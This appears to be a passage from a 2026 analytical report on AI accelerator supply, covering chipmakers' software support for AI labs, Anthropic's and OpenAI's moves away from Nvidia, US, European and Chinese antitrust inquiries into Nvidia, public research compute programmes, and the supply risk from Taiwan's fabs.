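Nvidia's good first-day results don't show that early access is unimportant, because the people who wrote the software for its chips may have had early access themselves. The day after V4's release, LMSYS published an account of SGLang's support for it, describing a new memory system, several new kernels and a training run on 32 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. That would be a lot of work for one day. LMSYS thanks DeepSeek for "the Day-0 collaboration", and vLLM's developers thank DeepSeek's leadership for its "trust and support". Neither team explicitly says it had the model before release, but SGLang's team very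 probably did.

DeepSeek had also tested its expert kernel on Nvidia GPUs before the release. So even if DeepSeek kept V4 from Nvidia, as Reuters reported, Nvidia's customers lost very little.

AMD had no comparable help, but its trouble began before the reported change of policy. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. Lack of early access therefore can't fully explain AMD's poor start with V4, and its immature software was probably a large part of the reason.

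AMD has been ready on time when a lab worked with it. Four days after V4's release, AMD (2026) announced day-0 support for a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi and called itself one of the first chipmakers to offer it. In August AMD (2026) did the same for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. These announcements are weak evidence of speed, and the one for Qwen lists "benchmark placeholders" among its highlights. AMD also says its chips led Nvidia's on MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, within days of the model's launch, before Nvidia caught up. That comparison is a better test, although AMD was using 4-bit numbers and Nvidia 8-bit.

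Huawei's progress since R1 suggests that a head start helps, although Huawei's software had also improved. Other Chinese chips also ran V4. According to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said on launch day that its software had adapted V4 Flash to more than eight chip architectures, including those of Hygon and Moore Threads. That weakens the claim by Shan and colleagues that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software was ready, though Flash is a much smaller model than Pro and the academy's statement includes no speeds.

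### Deliberate favour, or attention to the biggest?

In the V4 release, DeepSeek apparently favoured a chipmaker, rather than the reverse, and its motive is uncertain. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted by Reuters, suspected a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage. Another explanation is that DeepSeek planned to run part of its service on Huawei's chips, and Huawei's software needed more work than Nvidia's.

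The agreements with Anthropic and Meta are deliberate, but they look like ordinary treatment of very large customers. Anthropic hasn't tied itself to one supplier, since its later agreement with AMD also promises "deep engineering collaboration".

Nvidia's work with DeepSeek fits the idea that chipmakers' attention follows popular models. Nvidia helped the Chinese lab even though it could legally buy only weaker versions of Nvidia's chips. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that Nvidia said its aim was "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". In other words, a popular model that runs well on Nvidia's chips helps sell them to everyone. Nvidia kept working on DeepSeek's models after the lab reportedly shut it out. It published results for V4 on its chips and promised further tuning. It later released its own 4-bit version of V4 Flash,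 which vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists among the supported versions.

In June 2026, Nvidia merged code from its main rival, AMD, into NIXL, a library that moves KV caches between machines, so that NIXL also works on AMD's GPUs. A year earlier, Nvidia had said it would not help AMD adapt to changes in a different communication library.

Evidence is lacking for the more serious charge that a chipmaker has refused to help a lab, or delayed a fix, to benefit the lab's competitor. The TensorRT-LLM fault doesn't support this charge, because it hurt Nvidia's own product and careless testing explains it well enough.

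The lack of evidence of favouritism is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Chipmakers don't publish how many engineers they assign to each customer, and the technical terms of their contracts are mostly secret. InferenceX tests models with public weights, so it can't show how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's private models run. A convincing test would be to compare two labs that spend similar amounts on the same chips and check whether one gets earlier access, more engineers or faster repairs.

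On present evidence, customer size and model popularity explain most of the differences in software support between labs. A small lab with an unusual model is at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it, because it places small orders and few outside developers write kernels for a model with few users. Such a lab has to write its own kernels, with AI tools if it can, or choose a design that existing kernels already support.

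### Nvidia also makes models

Nvidia develops a family of models called Nemotron, so it competes with some of the labs it supplies. A lab that sends Nvidia an unreleased model may reveal the model's size, layer design and number formats to a competitor. Nvidia's own model team could also learn about future chips before any customer does, and Nvidia could tune its software for Nemotron before it does so for a rival model.

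Nvidia's other interests favour different labs. It has invested in OpenAI and agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it gains if they do well. It also runs other labs' models for developers through its own online service. In its dealings with DeepSeek, it proposed selling the lab's model as a product for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

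The strongest restraint on Nvidia is the risk of losing orders. Data-centre sales make up most of its revenue, and a large lab that suspected Nvidia of misusing the lab's secrets could move future orders to Google, Amazon or AMD. A small lab can't threaten Nvidia with the loss of a large order, and it has no way to check how Nvidia uses what it learns. Still, Nvidia's own model, Nemotron, doesn't appear to have gained a decisive advantage. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues rated Nemotron 3 Ultra below the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at coding.

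## Can an AI lab free itself from one chipmaker?

A lab that wants to depend less on Nvidia can port its software to a rival's accelerators, rent chips that a cloud company designed for itself, or design its own. Porting requires skilled engineers and chips to test on. Renting usually requires a multi-year contract, often with a company that sells competing models. Designing a chip takes years and pays off only for a lab that needs a great many. Anthropic is pursuing all three, and OpenAI plans to start deploying its first chip at the end of 2026.

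### Claude's move to AMD

Shan and colleagues report that in July 2026 Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. Anthropic gave investors a more precise account in November, before it went public. Its Claude Mythos Preview model took about three days to get one internal model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X, compared with 6 to 12 months with the usual methods, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels, with little human intervention.

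A footnote in the investor material limits the claim to prompt processing for that one model. It doesn't cover training, the rest of inference or every performance improvement. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) describes the same narrow result. Brown's account and the investor material may well refer to the same work, since a weekend is about three days, but Brown's version sounds like a complete port. The investor material is more reliable because companies can be sued for misleading investors.

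AMD confirmed in July that Anthropic was already using MI355Xs, but its announcement included no times or speeds for the port. The only published measurement is therefore the three days Claude took to reach "usable" performance. Anthropic's account omits the chips' speed in tokens per second and how their cost compared with Nvidia's, and it gives little detail about what people did. Brown set Claude the goal, and people presumably supplied the chips and decided when the result was good enough.

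A model ported to another company's chips can work but still run slowly. In SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, an AMD MI355X system running the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave each user 6.6 tokens a second until engineers corrected how the serving software, vLLM, chose an attention kernel. The same chips then gave each user 78.9 tokens a second with the same number of simultaneous requests.

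After the prompts, Anthropic also still had to get the chips to write answers, which requires kernels that use memory bandwidth well and software to manage the KV caches. The caches matter even more for AI agents, which return to the same long conversation many times. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this kind of work, in which over 95% of the input is already in the cache. In a conversation of a million tokens, the chips would process at most 50,000 afresh and fetch the rest. Porting only prompt processing can still be useful, since large services often read prompts and write answers on separate groups of chips.

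The comparison with 6 to 12 months depends on where a lab starts. Modular (2025), which sells software designed to run on several makers' chips, tuned that software for AMD's MI355X in 14 days. The software ran on the new chip without changes, so the company's engineers could spend the 14 days making it faster. A lab that has written all its code for one maker's chips has much more to replace.

### Do AI-written kernels help everyone?

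Cheaper ports should help small labs most. AMD says its new Helios racks produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the competition. If a lab got that full benefit, its cost per token would fall by

1 − 1 ÷ 1.3 = 23%.

Suppose a conventional port takes 30 engineers nine months, at $500,000 a year each. It would cost about $11 million, which the lab would recover after moving $49 million of inference spending to the new chips. Anthropic could do that quickly. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). For a company that size, AI-written kernels mainly save time. A start-up that spends $5 million a year on inference would need almost ten years to recover the cost of a conventional port, so it wouldn't try. If AI cut the cost to $300,000,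 the start-up would recover it in about three months.

Labs that do no porting themselves will also get some of the benefit. AMD and Anthropic have agreed to use Claude to speed up development of ROCm, AMD's software platform, and improvements to the public version help every AMD customer. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, which Shan and colleagues consider an advantage because coding agents can work on them directly.

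Agents need accelerators to test their code, so faster coding won't help much if the new code has to wait for them. An engineer working on multi-server inference used to need a couple of servers, but can now run dozens of agents at once. If each of 24 agents had its own eight-GPU server, that engineer would need 192 GPUs instead of 16. A large lab can borrow them from its own fleet for a weekend, while a start-up would have to rent them. AMD wanted its vLLM tests to be at least 90% as extensive as Nvidia's by July, but a shortage of test machines has set that work back.

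Nvidia can use coding agents too, and it has far more machines to test on. AI may therefore make AMD's chips good enough for many more models without closing the speed gap with Nvidia's. For now, labs with the best models and spare chips benefit most. Anthropic has both, but it has reported only one partial port, done by a model it sells. The approach will soon be tested again, because the MI455X chips Anthropic has ordered need different kernels from the MI355X.

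### Renting from Google and Amazon

Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. It has to maintain software for each, but it can run each job on the chip that suits it. It can also shift new orders if one supplier raises prices or falls behind.

Converge Digest lists an agreement with Amazon from April 2026 for up to five gigawatts of capacity, covering Trainium2 to Trainium4. Anthropic also has a deal worth about $36 billion for Google's chips, according to a Reuters report summarized in 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic为什么都开始自己造芯片？* (2026). The table adds the AMD and Microsoft deals described earlier and a May agreement for over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus 1 data centre:

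| Chips | Announced or reported size |
|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | up to 5 GW |
| AMD MI455X | up to 2 GW |
| Nvidia GPUs | about 1.3 GW |
| Google TPU | about $36 billion |

The table leaves out some deals, including a six-year, $45 billion contract for Nvidia's Rubin chips at a data centre in West Virginia, which 凤凰网 also describes, citing a Reuters report. So Nvidia's real total is higher than 1.3 gigawatts, but Anthropic still doesn't depend on Nvidia alone.

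This variety comes with huge financial obligations. Compute costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reports that the company wants to set up its own data centres. Downing counts about $800 billion in TPU and GPU contracts, so that total and Forlini's $567 billion presumably cover different commitments.

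Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic. Amazon invested $5 billion under the April agreement and may add up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If its sales fall short, Anthropic could lose expected funding just when it has to pay for the chips.

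A lab that turns to TPUs to escape Nvidia can end up relying on Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, for both chips and credit. In one reported deal, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. This is probably the Google deal in the table, since the sums match. Broadcom would protect the lenders holding the safest debt if the chips lost more value than expected. Rijo also describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes that cover rent on Anthropic's chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, so $1 billion borrowed would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years. These deals may overlap with the $63 billion one that Broadcom is backing, so the amounts can't be added together.

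### OpenAI designs its own chip

OpenAI and Broadcom developed Jalapeño, an inference accelerator that OpenAI wants to make answers faster and cheaper. OpenAI drew on its knowledge of its own models, kernels and future products, but the chip isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Its processing cores and HBM are divided into slices so that each group of cores works mostly with nearby memory, and a separate network coordinates them.

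OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026 and plans to begin deploying it at the end of the year, according to ifeng (凤凰网). Production should increase gradually during 2027. Work on the chip started much earlier. TSMC's usual timetable is three to five years, so a chip for 2027 would have been started between 2022 and 2024.

In August OpenAI published results from the InferenceX benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* gives the comparisons with Nvidia's racks:

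| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's output per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, from OpenAI | GB200 | 1.9 times Nvidia's |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times |

Jalapeño also answered 1.7 to 3.6 times as quickly. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, without using methods that predict several tokens at once on either chip, although operators of Nvidia's chips commonly use them. When OpenAI used such a method on the GB300, Jalapeño's peak lead in efficiency fell to about 1.5 times. OpenAI published no comparison with Rubin, the newer Nvidia chip that will be Jalapeño's real competitor in 2027. However, the tests used the first version of Jalapeño's silicon, and a revised version is expected to deliver about 25% more output per watt.

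Output per kilowatt matters most where electricity is scarce, but output per chip matters more if packaging or memory is scarce. The GB300 produces 20–25% more per chip, so matching 100 of them would take 120 to 125 Jalapeños. Each Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, against 1,400 for what is presumably the GB300, so the Jalapeños would need about 40% less power. Each has 216 gigabytes of HBM, against the GB300's 288, so together they would need only 6–10% less memory. The chip could therefore save OpenAI a lot of electricity, but it would do little to ease a memory shortage.

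Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia quoted by TechRadar, called Jalapeño "the biggest competitive threat to NVIDIA". Harrowell noted that roughly half of spending on AI infrastructure comes from companies that already design chips or could. Google's case supports the argument, since its own TPUs make up almost four-fifths of its computing power. Microsoft and Meta are weaker examples, because their chip programmes produce far fewer chips than Google's and Amazon's, according to Epoch AI.

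OpenAI isn't about to leave Nvidia either. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, has said the company still needs a lot of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee $105 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

### Anthropic's chip plans

Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. According to Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, it is co-designing an inference chip that Samsung will reportedly manufacture. Later in August, Reuters reported that Anthropic had hired chip engineers from Google and OpenAI and had also considered training chips. It had considered buying the chip start-up MatX for about $7 billion, but dropped the idea and began discussing a partnership instead.

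A lab needs many chips to justify such a project. The MatX price of $7 billion would add $7,000 to the cost of each accelerator if spread over a million of them, and $70,000 if spread over 100,000.

Anthropic is using Claude to help design the chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. This may shorten design, but it wouldn't speed up manufacturing. If Claude halved the usual two to three years of design, and qualification and scaling up production still took one to two years, a project that began in August 2026 would reach volume production between mid-2028 and early 2030.

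### Which suppliers stay the same?

Changing the chip's designer usually leaves its manufacturer in place:

| Chip | Foundry | Memory | Broadcom's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | TSMC | 12 stacks of HBM4 | Network switches and signal repeaters |
| Google TPU | TSMC | HBM | Development partner, supplier and financial backer |
| Amazon Trainium | TSMC | HBM | None announced |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Very probably TSMC | 6 stacks of HBM4 | Development partner |
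| Anthropic's planned chip | Samsung, according to reports | Not announced | Not announced |

TSMC is the likely maker of Jalapeño because it has about 90% of the advanced packaging market and makes Broadcom's TPUs.

Using four chip designers does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on a single foundry, because TSMC makes the processors for all four. If Anthropic divided its orders equally among the designers, they would score 2,500 by designer on the concentration index from the first section, but they would still score 10,000 by foundry, the same as a monopoly.

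Moving to AMD even adds a supplier, Broadcom, that Nvidia's customers can avoid. Nvidia makes its own switches for linking the GPUs in a rack, while each of AMD's Helios racks needs 12 switch chips and more than 550 signal repeaters from Broadcom. No other company sells a fast enough switch, according to Shan and colleagues. Each MI455X also has 50% more HBM than a Rubin GPU but only 14% more peak 8-bit computing power. AMD lists outside manufacturers and memory supply among the risks to its deal with Anthropic.

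Buying from a second chip designer lets a lab bargain over price and keep some work going if Rubin is delayed or Nvidia's software has a fault. But if TSMC's packaging lines or the HBM makers are already full, an order moved from Nvidia to AMD or Google has to wait for the same capacity. Switching then increases the total supply of accelerators only if the new chips use less of whatever is scarce. AMD's use of 2nm wafers helps a little, because most of its rivals are competing for 3nm.

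Anthropic's reported plan with Samsung is the only one of these projects that could move production of the processor away from TSMC. Samsung also makes HBM, so Anthropic might be able to buy both from one company. Anthropic would then depend on a foundry that was still struggling with 2nm yields in mid-2026. Samsung, like TSMC, also buys its EUV machines from ASML.

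## What can governments do about unequal access to chips at home?

A large lab can bargain with several chip designers, while a start-up or a university usually rents whatever a cloud company offers. Governments can use competition law against chipmakers, buy computing power for researchers, or put domestic customers ahead of foreign ones. These measures mostly change who gets chips, and none of them adds much to the total supply while TSMC and the HBM makers are working at full capacity.

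### What would a competition authority have to prove?

Neither US nor EU law forbids monopoly itself. An authority has to show that a company has market power and that it used this power to shut out rivals, rather than just selling a better product. Nvidia's share of about 86% would make market power fairly easy to show. Showing that it shut out rivals depends on the theory of harm, which is the authority's account of how particular conduct damages competition.

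One theory is tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who also take another. In the US, the authority must show that the two products are separate, that the seller has power over the first, that buyers had no real choice, and that rivals in the second market lost substantial business. CUDA fits this test badly because Nvidia gives it away, and a court might not treat a chip and the software for programming it as separate products. France's competition authority warned in 2024 that the industry depended on CUDA, but dependence doesn't prove abuse. Nvidia's licence terms are more useful evidence. Developers noticed in 2024 that the terms forbade reverse-engineering the output of CUDA's tools to run it on other companies' chips.

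Networking equipment fits better, since Broadcom and others sell it separately. US officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report. During a shortage, that offer could be worth more than a discount. To prove Nvidia made the offer, officials would need contracts, emails or testimony from customers, none of which is public.

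A chipmaker can also reward exclusivity. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that US officials feared Nvidia was penalizing customers who also bought from rivals. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 accelerators, and its customers' software obliges it to buy 80 of them from Nvidia. Nvidia charges $40,000 each but takes 10% off if the company buys all 100:

all 100 from Nvidia: 100 × $36,000 = $3.6 million

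only 80 from Nvidia: 80 × $40,000 = $3.2 million

The difference is $400,000, so a rival has to sell the other 20 for $20,000 each, half of Nvidia's list price, just to match the offer. The general rule is

discount a rival needs = Nvidia's discount ÷ share of the order open to rivals.

European authorities often check whether an equally efficient rival could match such an offer without losing money. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 2026, so a $40,000 chip would cost it about $10,000. In this example, a rival with the same costs could match the 10% discount, and would lose money only if less than about 13% of the order were open to rivals. A threat to deliver fewer chips is more serious, because a rival can't make up for missing Nvidia chips by cutting its own prices.

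The authority would also have to show that exclusive deals cover a large part of the market. That looks difficult to show for the biggest customers, since Microsoft and Meta buy from AMD, and Google and Amazon have their own chips. Smaller clouds are more likely to be tied to one supplier. Such cases can also take many years. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, largely over rebates to computer makers, and lost its final appeal over the rebates in October 2024.

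Favouring customers in which the seller owns shares is even harder to prove. The authority would have to find similar customers who got worse prices or later deliveries because Nvidia had no stake in them, and then show that this weakened competition between labs or clouds. EU law forbids a dominant company to discriminate in this way, while US law gives companies more freedom to choose their customers. *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (LeMagIT, August 2026) reported that Nvidia risked a lawsuit over the financing it arranges for "neoclouds", young cloud companies that buy its chips. Nvidia's investments are public but its delivery schedules are not, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies get chips sooner or just order more.

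Mergers are easier to challenge, because an authority can act on probable future harm without proving past misconduct. If the target is a rival, the authority must show that the target was a significant competitor or would have become one. If the target is a gateway, a service that other companies need to reach their customers, the authority must show that the buyer could use it against rivals and would gain by doing so.

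### The US inquiries into Nvidia

The Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's business practices under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. The inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. 鲍 reports that it also covers Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD, which makes a program that schedules jobs on supercomputers, and Run:ai, whose software gets more work out of AI chips. Nvidia has promised to keep SchedMD's software open.

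The second inquiry concerns Groq, a start-up that designed inference chips. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and to hire many of its key employees, including its chief executive, according to a letter to Nvidia from Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion. The senators wrote that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

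The Justice Department opened its inquiry soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that this statement doesn't answer the charge, and explains that the charge is hard to prove because Groq still exists and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control of a company.

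The department has an argument, because under US merger rules officials must disregard the form of a deal that companies designed to avoid notification and judge its substance. But the penalty for failing to notify is small, a little over $53,000 a day at the 2025 rate. From the day of the announcement to early December 2026, it would total about $18 million, less than 0.1% of the deal's price. Stanciuc thinks the government is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Groq's leaders have already moved to Nvidia, so undoing it might not restore Groq as a competitor.

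The third inquiry concerns Nvidia's agreement on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of that goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion is for retaining employees (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). The site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. A year earlier, Hugging Face had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want one dominant investor (Fortune, 2026).

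Reuters reported on 28 October that officials were asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia could, for example, make versions of models tuned for its own chips easier to find, or delay support for AMD's. It would have a strong incentive to steer developers towards its chips. Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year, and Fortune (2026) calculates that the price is 86 times that. Nvidia's sales were $96.2 billion in the quarter to July, so a 0.04% increase would bring in as much as Hugging Face's whole business does.

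It is less clear whether Nvidia could do much harm, because anyone can copy an open model to another site, and developers might leave if Hugging Face became less useful to people with other chips. Jensen Huang has said that the site will stay open to the whole industry and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's technology, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The department could make that promise legally binding as a condition of approval. The condition would have to cover search rankings and software support as well as access, because Nvidia could use either to favour its own products while keeping the site open to everyone.

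Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. By 29 October the Justice Department had not announced a second request, a demand for documents that puts a merger on hold, 方 reports. The department was still reviewing Nvidia's deals on antitrust grounds on 25 November, according to The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), and had brought no case.

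Politics could affect the outcome of the antitrust reviews. In November, Trump pushed for Huang's return as chief executive after a resignation, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said he had no reason to call Nvidia "anything other than a good corporate citizen". Blanche was answering questions about national security in connection with separate investigations of chip exports. His remark gives little reason to expect an antitrust lawsuit soon, though it doesn't settle the reviews.

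### Europe and China

The French case is the most advanced in Europe. Investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and the French competition authority later opened a separate case on the company. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the authority's head of investigations said in July 2026 that they were "nearing the end" but gave no date. The case was still open in late October. The authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For Nvidia, that would be over $21 billion, based on sales of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. On 4 December France also hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities about the main inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*,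 2026).

The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, one of the deals US officials are reviewing, without conditions in December 2024. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, but found that Run:ai had no significant market position and that customers had other options. Hugging Face is a far more prominent platform, so Nvidia can't count on the same decision about it.

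China's antitrust case against Nvidia grew out of conditions like those the US might impose on Hugging Face. In 2020 China's market regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on the condition that it not force customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together and that it keep supplying China on fair terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law and said it would investigate further. Nvidia said it complied with the law. The finding is weak evidence that Nvidia tied its products together, because the regulator published few details and acted during a trade dispute with the US, whose export controls had stopped Nvidia from supplying some of the chips.

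### Does Nvidia simply make better products?

In its defence, Nvidia says customers choose its chips because they work better, and there is good evidence for this. Its B200 ran DeepSeek V4 several times as fast as AMD's comparable chip did, mainly because of software. Nvidia's largest customers also keep buying its chips even though they have the money and skill to switch.

Nvidia's rivals are growing too. Google, Amazon and AMD have all won large orders, and investors are still funding new designers. SambaNova raised $350 million, Axelera $250 million and MatX $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). The large rivals are better evidence of competition than the start-ups, because the three sums together equal about one day of Nvidia's revenue, and Groq, one of the best-known start-ups, has lost its leaders to Nvidia.

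Nvidia's 75% margin could come from market power but doesn't prove it, because memory makers have earned even higher margins during the shortage with three firms competing. The defence that Nvidia won its share with better chips is convincing, but an authority can still prosecute tying or threats to customers.

Even a successful case might do little for small buyers. A ban on linking GPU deliveries to networking orders would help Broadcom and give cloud companies more choice, at Nvidia's expense, but it wouldn't produce any extra GPUs. A duty to treat all customers equally would go further and shift some supply away from favoured customers, but it would be hard to write. For example, if Nvidia had to divide its chips in proportion to orders, customers could get more by inflating their orders. If two customers each ordered 100 chips and only 100 were available, each would get 50, but one could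 raise its share to 75 by ordering 300.

### How much computing power do governments provide?

A government can also pay for researchers' computing directly. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers or for donated cloud credits and other help from companies. Britain bought its own supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, while India subsidizes the rent on GPUs that private companies own.

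| Programme | Size | Compared with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, at launch | 3.77 exaFLOPS, or about 3,800 H100s if measured in 16-bit arithmetic | 0.08% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 0.11% |
| India's AI mission | about 38,000 GPUs of several kinds | under 0.8% if the average GPU is weaker than an H100 |
| Solstice, planned for a US national laboratory | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | about 4.5% |

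If Isambard-AI's chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of their 16-bit peak, the whole machine would need almost 18 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take just over five days. Academics could therefore train mid-sized models, and test or modify large ones that others have released, without a company's permission.

Isambard-AI cost about £225 million, or £41,000 per chip. At that price, a machine with 1% of Google's computing power would cost about £2.1 billion, not counting electricity or replacing the chips a few years later. In 2023 a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full NAIRR over six years. That is $433 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every nine days in early 2026. In September 2025 the foundation offered only up to $35 million, for a centre to run the programme.

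Taxpayers pay for these programmes, which also leave fewer chips for other buyers during a shortage. The programmes also conflict somewhat with competition policy. Isambard-AI and Solstice both use Nvidia chips, so more researchers learn to write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A government that wants to strengthen Nvidia's rivals could buy some of its machines from them, though researchers would then lose time to less mature software.

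### Should domestic buyers come first?

The GAIN AI Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have required sellers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sellers would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

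Nvidia and its Chinese customers would have been worse off under the bill. Nvidia opposed it and said that its sales abroad didn't deprive American customers of anything. Amazon and Microsoft supported it, which makes commercial sense because a right of first refusal is worth most to companies with plenty of cash and data centres ready for the chips. Start-ups mostly rent chips, so they would have gained only if the cloud companies passed on some of the extra capacity.

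The Commerce Department adopted a similar idea in January 2026, when it agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Exporters had to certify that the sales wouldn't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half the volume sold in the US.

Nvidia's claim that exports take nothing away from American buyers is plausible for finished H200s, an older chip that many of those buyers no longer want, but less plausible for the parts inside them. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 100,000 of them use about as much memory as 49,000 of the newer B300s. If memory is the bottleneck and its makers can switch production between the types the two chips use, exporting H200s reduces the supply of new chips at home. A rule that only requires sellers to offer H200s to Americans first would not prevent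 this. The January rule's condition on foundry capacity addresses part of the problem but doesn't cover memory.

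## What if Taiwan's fabs stopped, and can production move?

Competition law, public supercomputers and priority for domestic buyers can redistribute accelerators only while TSMC keeps making them. Most of its advanced fabs and nearly all its CoWoS lines are in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 62%. The share is higher for AI accelerators, because Samsung's and Intel's fabs make few of them.

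The same concentration gives Taiwan leverage. Other governments have a strong interest in its safety, and it can offer investment in new fabs when it negotiates over trade.

### When would deliveries stop?

By Epoch AI's estimates, a die takes about 16 weeks to become a shipped accelerator, and packaging and the steps after it take up the last eight. How long deliveries would continue therefore depends on which step stops.

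An earthquake that halted the fabs but spared the packaging plants and ports would leave about 16 weeks of dies on their way to customers. If it halted packaging, deliveries would continue for about eight weeks. TSMC recovered quickly from a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, with more than 70% of its tools working again within ten hours. It makes 2nm wafers in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, towards opposite ends of the island, so one earthquake is unlikely to stop all 2nm production. Packaging may be more exposed. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, forecasts that a single converted display factory will process 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, nearly a third of TSMC's estimated total.

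In a blockade, finished chips couldn't leave Taiwan either. Only packaged chips already abroad could still be made into accelerators, so deliveries would fall at once and end within about eight weeks. TSMC had 82 days of inventory in October 2026, according to 张, but much of that is probably unfinished wafers. A blockade would trap nearly all of it on the island. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks elsewhere to run out within weeks. The industry's reserve is also smaller because TSMC tries to keep its chips out of storage.

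A war could damage the fabs themselves, since many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites. Even intact fabs could lose power, supplies and staff. Bloomberg Economics says exports could take months to restart if the fabs stood idle. Turning a die into an accelerator takes 16 weeks, so if a blockade lasted three months and the fabs needed another three to recover, the first accelerators made from new wafers would ship almost ten months after the blockade began.

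### Which labs would run short first?

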